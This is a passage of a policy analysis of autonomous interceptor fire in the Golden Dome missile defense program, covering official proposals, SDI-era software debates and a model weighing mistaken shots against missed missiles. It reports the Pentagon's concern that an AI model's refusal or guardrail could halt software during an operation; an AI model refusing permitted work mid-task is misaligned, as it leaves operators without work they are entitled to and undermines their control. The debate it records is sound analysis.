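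Michael's main example is a Chinese hypersonic missile. The United States wants to hit it from space and has "90 seconds before it separates" and releases decoys. He said a person could not react fast enough and might be unable to pick out the payload by eye. He considered the risk low because the target is in space. This puts the example at the "no person" end of the scale, although he did not say whether a supervisor could call off the interceptor.

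SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a scenario with 90 seconds to respond, which has to include the interceptor's flight. If the 90 seconds run from launch, the American Physical Society's timings leave 45 seconds of flight for an interceptor launched automatically and 15 seconds for one launched only after identification. Michael is right that a person would not have time to approve such a shot. Even an automated shot might fail, because few interceptors would be close enough.

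The decoys weaken his example. They work better for a ballistic warhead in space than for a glider, because air resistance soon separates light decoys from anything heavy. Picking out the payload is also an identification task, which the midcourse system's kill vehicle already does by itself after a person has authorized the engagement.

Michael's other example is a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers on the base sleep. He was comfortable with it making mistakes because missing a drone does little harm. He did not discuss what happens if it hits the wrong target, as an American laser had done at the Mexican border the month before.

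He also said that the Pentagon would not consider a system ready if it posed a real risk to civilians, and that AI was not yet far more accurate than people. He compared military autonomy to self-driving cars, which could save lives, and suggested that better identification might have prevented Kuwait's shootdown of American jets. He spoke only days after the shootdown, which still has no published explanation.

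### The dispute with Anthropic

Michael told the hypersonic story to explain why the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The military was already using Claude on classified networks for work such as intelligence analysis and planning. Anthropic's contracts excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

According to a defense official, Michael asked at a January 2026 meeting whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an ICBM heading for the United States. The official described the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported both accounts in *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown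 with Anthropic* (2026).

Michael's account partly supports the company. SecurityWeek quotes him as saying that Anthropic offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and a drone swarm. He rejected this approach because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. The Pentagon instead demanded that AI companies permit "all lawful use." Michael also worried that a guardrail or refusal might stop the software during an operation and put troops at risk, according to Fortune (2026).

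*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Amodei allowed that they "may prove critical for our national defense," but argued that the most advanced AI models at the time were not reliable enough to power them and that the oversight they needed did not yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

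President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, under a rule intended for foreign adversaries, and the company said it would sue. Michael said Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The two sides seem to have been closer on missile defense than their quarrel suggests. Michael and Amodei both thought that some autonomous weapons would be necessary and doubted that current AI was ready for the riskier ones. They disagreed about whether a supplier may set limits by contract or only the government may decide. It is unclear how far Anthropic's agreement on missile defense went, since helping to track a missile is very different from firing at it without human involvement. Anthropic disputes parts of Michael's account of the talks.

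In these exchanges, neither side said which step of an engagement Claude would perform. Phalanx has fired automatically for decades without a language model. Michael's fear that a model might refuse mid-fight is reasonable for any step that depends on one. The Pentagon could avoid the problem by keeping language models out of the firing step and using them for slower work, such as combining reports.

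Chief Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said during the dispute that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons. He must have meant something narrower than the directive's definition, because that definition covers automatic modes on weapons the Navy and Army already field.

### Lisa Porter's case for removing people

Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, made the most explicit proposal to remove people from command and control. She spoke at an August 2025 event transcribed in *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors*, from the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for more missile defense. Porter said there would be no man in the loop or on it, because the timelines support only "distributed, decentralized and fully autonomous command and control." Sherman (2025), in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle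 management, former DOD official says*, contrasts her plan with generals in bunkers studying wall-sized screens.

Porter gave three main reasons. Russia or China would attack with many missiles at once, so many sensors would have to guide many interceptors. The enemy would also disrupt communications, so no command center would see the whole battle, and each part of the defense would have to act on whatever information it had. Finally, she calculated that an interceptor chasing a hypersonic glider must manage by itself for less than about seven seconds, between its last tracking update and the moment its own seeker must find the target.

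The seven-second figure is evidence for autonomous guidance, but it has little to do with engagement authority. By then the interceptor is already in flight, and an officer could have approved the launch a minute or more earlier.

Her argument from numbers is better, though approving a whole salvo at once would answer part of it. Michael Griffin, a former under secretary of defense who spoke beside Porter, said that a midcourse interceptor has 10 or 20 minutes to reach its target. He called shooting at ICBMs during the boost phase "a fool's errand." Dropping that mission from Golden Dome, as he advised, would remove one of the strongest reasons for automatic fire. Griffin nevertheless agreed with Porter about autonomy.

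Porter's strongest argument concerns communications. An officer's approval has to reach the launcher or satellite, and if the enemy jams the link, the interceptor does not launch. A commander could prepare for this by authorizing any unit that loses contact to fire automatically, for a limited time and only against specified targets. People would remain in control the rest of the time.

She also expects the enemy to feed false data to the sensors, which is as much a reason against her proposal as for it. A fully autonomous system would fire on a convincing fake without anyone checking it first. An officer looking at the same data might well be fooled too, so human approval helps most when the officer has a separate source of information.

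Porter wants to start experimenting with autonomy soon, with perhaps five incoming missiles, even in cases that people could handle. She said it was an open question how decentralized units would avoid wasting interceptors on the same target. Her experiments could be very useful if they also included friendly aircraft and, for comparison, a crew that approved its own shots. Without those, they would show that the software can fire, but not how often it fires at the wrong target.

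### The proposals compared

| Who | Role | Proposal | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guetlein | Program official | Human in the loop in peacetime, more automation as the threat accelerates | Starts at approval; end point not stated |
| Holmes | Program official | AI presents options to decision-makers | Machine recommends |
| Lozano | Other official (Army) | AI-enabled fire control with fewer soldiers | Person approves; each shot or a group not stated |
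| Michael | Other official | Autonomy matched to risk | No person in his two examples; otherwise varies |
| Porter and Griffin | Former officials | Fully autonomous command and control | No person |
| Wald | Contractor | Two operators on the loop | Person can veto |
| Warden | Contractor | Special governance for AI in fire control | Not stated |
| Gopalaswamy and Dant | Defense industry | Rules written in advance for the layer in orbit | No human decision on each shot in a large attack |

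The former officials go furthest from human approval, while the program's own officials stay closest to it. People who have left office can speak more freely, so Porter may be saying what some serving officials think. But she and Griffin no longer answer for a mistaken shot, and they spoke a year before the program's large tests of 2026.

### Who moves the slider?

Gopalaswamy and Dant accept that people cannot approve every shot in a mass attack, but they object that Guetlein has described "a slider without deciding who moves it." They ask who determines that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system then carries out on its own, and which it rejects. They also ask what it does with a track that could be a launch or debris, and what happens once an enemy learns to move the slider.

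Under existing doctrine, a commander in a theater of war tightens or loosens the weapons control status. For homeland missile defense, the authority to fire originates with the President. Neither arrangement settles who may switch an orbital system to automatic fire. Riki Ellison, who chairs the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, said in August 2025 that Northern Command and Space Command were still working out responsibility for the space-based defenses. Northern Command has since created a task force to operate Golden Dome's defenses, but that does not establish how much its commander may delegate to software.

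An enemy might exploit the slider if it knew what triggers automatic fire. Suppose, for example, that the system switches to automatic fire when satellites detect 20 launches within a minute. An enemy could fire 20 cheap rockets to trigger the switch, then use decoys to draw out interceptors without an officer to hold them back. It could also fire 19 real missiles and face the slower, human-approved defense. Keeping the number secret would help, although an enemy might learn something about it by watching how the defense reacts to large exercises.

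Requiring a second kind of evidence, such as a radar track, would make the switch harder to trick. But ground radars usually detect a distant missile well after satellites do, and boost-phase defense has to act before then. A switch that only a commander can move would also be harder to trick, but it would leave the defense weaker against a surprise attack, so the program has to accept some of one risk or the other.

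A slider is also useless if nobody has the authority to act. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 nights in a row. The base detected them but could not determine their purpose. Faster software would not have helped, because, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant, no one had the authority to act.

Planners propose writing and rehearsing the rules long before anyone needs them. They point to Israel's Home Front Command, which lets a radar detection trigger a public warning within seconds with no person involved. Israel wrote those rules beforehand and tested them against thousands of real launches. The comparison supports advance rules better than it supports automatic fire, because a false siren sends people to shelters, while an interceptor fired by mistake may destroy something. The doctrine package on an Aegis ship is a closer model because a named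 person, the captain, decides when to activate it.

Orbital interceptors will have no such record of real attacks. Planners could partly compensate by having the software monitor every satellite launch and missile test in the world with its weapons disconnected, and recording each time it would have fired. This would measure false alarms under ordinary conditions, but it would provide much less evidence of how the software handles deliberate deception.

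Gopalaswamy and Dant also complain that the government has bought interceptors and launches but not the rule connecting a sensor to a shooter, a model for rehearsing that rule, or a test of whether it works. They want a neutral company to combine everyone's equipment and expect the work to go to integration contractors, so they are arguing partly for their own industry. Companies were already writing fire-control software in December 2025, so the complaint needs some qualification, but writing the software does not settle who may authorize it to fire.

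Michael gave the closest thing to an official answer seven months earlier, when he said the military was developing procedures for each scenario. These procedures could be the advance rules that Gopalaswamy and Dant want, but Michael did not say who would decide during an attack which scenario applied.

### Other countries and forces overseas

France, Britain, China and the United States have said they would keep a human involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Pentagon reaffirmed the American pledge in February 2026. These pledges do not cover interceptors without nuclear warheads, so the four governments could keep them while letting such interceptors fire automatically.

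Golden Dome's command system could also be extended to American forces deployed overseas, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control*. A setting that is safe to use against missiles above the atmosphere could be dangerous overseas, where friendly jets and airliners share the sky with the targets. Patriot had trouble with an automatic mode adapted from a higher-altitude defense, which is a good reason to write separate rules for each theater.

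### What is decided and what is not

Only a few points look settled. Under the Army's 2019 manual, the release authority must approve fire on each threat before the ground-based interceptors launch. The Pentagon has decided that its AI suppliers may not restrict lawful uses. The main limits on automatic fire are therefore the law and the Pentagon's own directive, which does not require a person to approve each shot. Smaller crews, automatic boost-phase fire and the sliding scale are still proposals.

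Officials have not said publicly whether one setting would govern all of Golden Dome or each layer would have its own, what an interceptor should do when it loses contact, or how the system would return to human approval after an attack. They also have not said whether an officer could call off an interceptor that has left its satellite. Engineers may settle that question before the others, when they design the prototypes that contractors plan to fly in 2027.

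## Arguments about error and escalation in orbit

American officials first had to justify letting weapons in orbit fire automatically in the 1980s, under the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Reagan proposed in 1983 to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." At a Senate hearing in 1984, senators pressed them on whether computers would have to order boost-phase interception. The debate that followed was mostly about whether the software would work during an attack, and less about whether it might fire when there was none. Firing in error could be worse than missing some missiles, because a defense that misses some may still be useful, but shooting down another country's satellite launcher could start a war.

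### The software dispute of 1985

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for military aircraft, resigned from SDI's panel on battle-management computing in June 1985. He explained why in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

Parnas based his case on how software fails. In an analog circuit, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so engineers who keep the parts within their normal range can rule out surprises. A program can work in one case and fail in the next, and it has too many cases to test them all. Programmers make large systems reliable by using them and fixing the errors they find. They could not do this with SDI, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the war would be too short for anyone to correct the program or, in most cases,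 to intervene. The programmers also wouldn't know beforehand what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, or which sensors and links would survive. Parnas wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

The panel he had left accepted much of this. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with its members that August, reported in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985) that they agreed existing methods could not produce the software then planned, and that artificial intelligence and mathematical proofs of programs would not solve the problem. But they thought a different design might solve it.

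That design appears in the panel's report, the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), which criticized contractors for choosing sensors and weapons first and treating the software as an accessory. The panel preferred a decentralized defense, in which nearby satellites would form "battle groups" that could fight largely on their own. It found that tight coordination, such as keeping two satellites from shooting at the same missile, improved performance by only about 20 percent, so a defender could give it up and deploy roughly a fifth more weapons instead. Engineers could then test a small part of the system and infer how the whole would perform. The panel compared this to testing ICBMs, where 16 hits in 20 tests lead planners to expect a similar share of hits in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

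The comparison is weaker for software because all the battle groups would probably run the same program, so an error in how it recognizes an attack would affect all of them at once. SDI's supporters made a similar argument for decentralization in the Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, which held that many small computers are less vulnerable to catastrophic failure than one central system. That is true if a computer breaks down or an enemy destroys it, but decentralization does not protect against a shared error or a successful hack. Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* points out that a cyberattack can turn a whole networked force against its own side, while the damage from a disloyal soldier is local.

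John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, objected in a draft called *Computing for SDI* (1985) that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex programs. Parnas had seen proofs only for programs of well under 500 lines, but in 2009 researchers proved the correctness of seL4, an operating-system core of nearly 9,000 lines, and proof tools have improved greatly since. Computing speed is no longer a serious obstacle, and cheaper launches favor the large, dispersed constellations that the Eastport group wanted.

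A proof establishes only that a program meets its specification. Borning (1987), a computer scientist who studied the risk of accidental nuclear war, considered specification errors perhaps the most pernicious kind, because the specification's writers must foresee every situation the system will meet. If the specification treats a certain heading as hostile, a verified program will fire at a satellite launcher on that heading. Software that learns from examples avoids some of these handwritten rules, but it needs data. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that self-driving cars have abundant real-world data to learn from and still make lethal mistakes, while an AI meant to detect a nuclear strike has no comparable data.

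The standard of success has changed too. Parnas measured SDI against Reagan's goal, and in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986) he argued that an untrustworthy defense would not let the United States abandon nuclear deterrence. A system that stopped only some missiles could meet Golden Dome's narrower current priorities. This makes missed missiles more acceptable, but not mistaken shots.

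### Is automatic fire in space low risk?

The Eastport group suggested that a "solely defensive force" might need less human control than nuclear missiles do, and noted that none of the space-based weapons it considered could damage anything on the ground. Emil Michael made a similar claim in 2026 about intercepting a Chinese hypersonic missile. The full argument has three premises: nobody is aboard the target, the act is defensive, and a wasted shot has minor consequences.

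All three hold reasonably well for a false alarm when no rocket has been launched. At 1:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska indicated that two submarine-launched missiles were heading for the United States, as Borning recounts in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* explains that warning centers compared signals from several sources and recognized the error within a few minutes. A worn-out 46-cent chip had caused it. An automatic boost-phase defense could not have waited those few minutes, but its interceptors would have had nothing to hit, which makes such an error less dangerous than one involving a real rocket.

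When an automatic system could first fire, it may still be impossible to tell whether a rocket is a missile or a satellite launcher. Many satellite launchers burn liquid fuel and accelerate more slowly than a modern ICBM, which should help distinguish them, but some are converted missiles. China and Russia also launch people into orbit. A policy that exempts missile defense from human review can overlook this. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation and a lethal shot. It exempts defenses against inbound munitions, because the target is a projectile already in flight. That makes sense for a shell about to hit a tank, but a rocket rising from a launch site in China is not yet known to be inbound and may be carrying astronauts.

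A test missile has no crew, so the first premise holds. But the country testing it would see an American weapon destroy part of its nuclear force in peacetime, and would have no reason to call that defensive. The shot would also reveal how the interceptor performs. Debris could fall in a third country along the missile's path.

An enemy could fire a cheap decoy rocket to draw interceptors away from a real missile. The decoy would need no warhead and would only have to resemble an ICBM for the first minute or so. Shooting at it would be a defensive act against a rocket with nobody aboard, but the shot would be expensive and, more seriously, would reduce the defender's coverage. By the American Physical Society's figures, covering one more solid-fuel rocket would take 1,600 extra interceptors, even with automatic fire, and cost $30 billion to $51 billion. At a tenth of those prices, each decoy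 would still force the defender to spend $3 billion or more. Waiting another 30 seconds to identify the rocket would expose the crudest decoys, but automatic fire is meant to avoid that wait.

A weapon able to hit an accelerating missile can probably also hit a satellite, which follows a predictable orbit. The second premise therefore depends on what other governments believe an interceptor is aimed at. Deaile reports in *Missile Defense Reimagined* that General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, has called for "orbital interceptors" that could project force in space as well as defend against threats passing through it. A Russian or Chinese officer who sees several interceptors launch from orbit may not be able to tell whether they are heading for a rocket or for the satellites that warn of an American attack.

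That officer would also have to guess whether anyone had ordered the shot. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* warns that an adversary would be judging American intentions from an automated process that even insiders would find hard to reconstruct. It recommends that such systems record what they observed, how confident they were, which options they weighed and which software version was running. These records could help Washington show that a shot was a mistake, but the other government might have to decide how to respond before anyone had read them.

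Satellites that defend themselves raise the same problem. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical American warning satellite that has seconds to dodge or deploy countermeasures against an approaching spacecraft, and asks who would be responsible for a resulting crisis. The article attributes too much of the difficulty to signal delay. A radio signal takes only about an eighth of a second to reach a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, 36,000 km up. Nearly all the delay comes from people analyzing the threat and getting permission to act. A commander could shorten it by delegating authority to an officer on the ground rather than to the satellite.

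The low-risk claim is therefore strongest for a missile that the defender has already identified as an attack. Michael assumed this in his example, which began with a Chinese hypersonic missile on its way to the United States. In the boost phase, the software has to decide before anyone can safely assume that the missile is an attack.

### Weighing a mistaken shot against a missed missile

Supporters of automatic fire can reply that no mistaken shot is as bad as a nuclear warhead reaching a city. That is true when comparing one mistake with one attack, but mistakes and attacks do not happen equally often.

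Martin Moore, who wrote most of the central software for the Cape Canaveral system that destroys rockets which veer off course, described a small version of this problem in a letter that Neumann published. Failing to destroy a rocket heading for a populated area could kill thousands of people, but destroying a healthy space shuttle by mistake was "equally unthinkable." Moore considered the risk of failure acceptably low, although nobody could fully test the system. An orbital defense has to work out what each rocket is and where it is going, which Cape Canaveral's safety officers already know before a launch.

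A simple formula compares the two errors. Automatic fire saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

r × q × L > f × w × D

Here r is the number of real attacks per year, q is how much automatic fire raises the chance of stopping the missile compared with human approval, and L is the number of people the missile would otherwise kill. f is the number of extra mistaken engagements per year, w is the chance that one of them starts a nuclear war, and D is the number of people that war would kill.

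Suppose that automatic fire raises the chance of stopping a missile by half, and that the missile would kill 500,000 people. Suppose also that satellites detect 300 harmless launches a year and the software mistakenly fires at one in 1,000 of them. If each mistake has a one in 10,000 chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people, it causes 10,000 expected deaths. At 0.3 mistakes a year, that is 3,000 expected deaths a year. The number of lives automatic fire would save each year depends on how often real attacks occur.

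| Real attacks | Expected deaths prevented per year | Expected deaths caused per year |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 25,000 | 3,000 |
| Once in 100 years | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Once in 1,000 years | 250 | 3,000 |

The two sides balance if an attack occurs about once every 83 years. No country has ever attacked the United States with an ICBM, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

These inputs are invented, and the least certain is w, the chance that a mistake leads to war. If w is one in 1,000, automatic fire is worthwhile only if attacks come at least once every eight years or so. If w is one in 100,000, one attack every 830 years is enough to justify it. The low-risk claim in effect sets w at zero, so that a mistake costs only the interceptor. If a life is valued at $10 million, a $32 million interceptor is worth about three lives, and automatic fire would be worthwhile even if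 an attack came once every 250,000 years. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about whether a mistaken shot could start a war.

The example also suggests that an error rate of one in 1,000 is too high for any government to tolerate. At the balance point, the system would fire at a harmless rocket about once every three years, or 25 times for every real attack. Showing that the error rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless launches without a mistake, or a century at 300 launches a year. Recordings of past launches could shorten this, provided the old sensors captured roughly what the new ones would.

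### Notifications, regional limits and alert levels

Governments can reduce the number of launches the software has to judge by announcing them in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles. If notices covered 90 percent of harmless launches and the system did not fire on those, mistakes in the example would fall to 0.03 a year, and a rate of one attack in 830 years would be enough to justify automatic fire.

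Launch notices do not always reach radar crews. In January 1995, Russian crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine because Norway's announcement had not reached them. A government could also announce a satellite launch as cover for an attack. The software could check a rocket's launch site, time and heading against the announcement, but its estimate of the heading is still rough when an automatic system has to fire.

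The defender could also restrict automatic fire to launches from one region. North Korea is the obvious choice, since it launches few rockets. With ten harmless launches a year and the same error rate, mistakes would cause an expected 100 deaths a year in the example. Automatic fire would then be worthwhile if North Korea attacked once in 2,500 years. Its solid-fuel missiles also make automatic fire more valuable.

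That estimate assumes a mistake over North Korea is no more likely to start a war than one elsewhere. A North Korean missile bound for the United States flies north over China and Russia, so American interceptors would descend toward the territory of two nuclear powers that might not know why. A regional limit would also exclude the Chinese missile in Michael's example, and it cannot cover missiles launched from submarines.

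A third option is to keep people in the loop in normal times and switch to automatic fire only in a crisis. A similar but more dangerous idea appeared during the Cold War. Borning describes a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin for a system that could launch about 50 nuclear missiles on satellite warning of a massive attack. The government would enable it only if American submarines had become vulnerable. The missiles could take off unarmed, and a coded command would arm them in flight. Borning objected that the Soviet Union might see the missiles coming and retaliate without knowing that they were unarmed, and that the plan relied on one kind of sensor when existing practice required two.

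Both objections also apply to orbital interceptors, though less strongly. An officer may be able to call off an interceptor in flight, but an opponent who sees the launch cannot count on the officer doing so. Boost-phase defense also has to rely mainly on one kind of sensor, infrared satellites. Unlike Garwin's missiles, the interceptors cannot destroy a city, so a mistaken launch is less likely to provoke immediate nuclear retaliation.

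Switching to automatic fire could itself alarm an opponent. Deaile notes that the United States has deployed only a few interceptors, and said so publicly, partly to reassure Russia and China that they could still retaliate after an American first strike. If a large orbital defense became fully active during a crisis, either country might conclude that Washington was preparing to strike first and shoot down any missiles that survived.

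The same satellites may serve both missile defense and nuclear warning, as the Eastport group expected SDI's sensors to do. A false track could then trigger interceptors and simultaneously alarm the officers who advise the President on retaliation. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* argues for keeping AI out of nuclear command systems because nobody can assure that it is safe. That advice would be hard to follow if AI labeled the tracks used for both missile defense and nuclear warning.

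A crisis makes a real attack more likely, which favors automatic fire. It also makes mistakes more dangerous, because the other side is already expecting an attack. Suppose attacks normally come once in 1,000 years and a crisis raises the rate to once in ten. In the example, the expected number of lives saved by automatic fire rises from 250 to 25,000 a year. But if a mistaken shot is also ten times as likely to start a war, expected deaths from mistakes rise from 3,000 to 30,000 a year, and automatic fire still does more harm than good. Opponents may also test missiles or move them as a show of strength during a crisis, which creates more launches that the software could misclassify.
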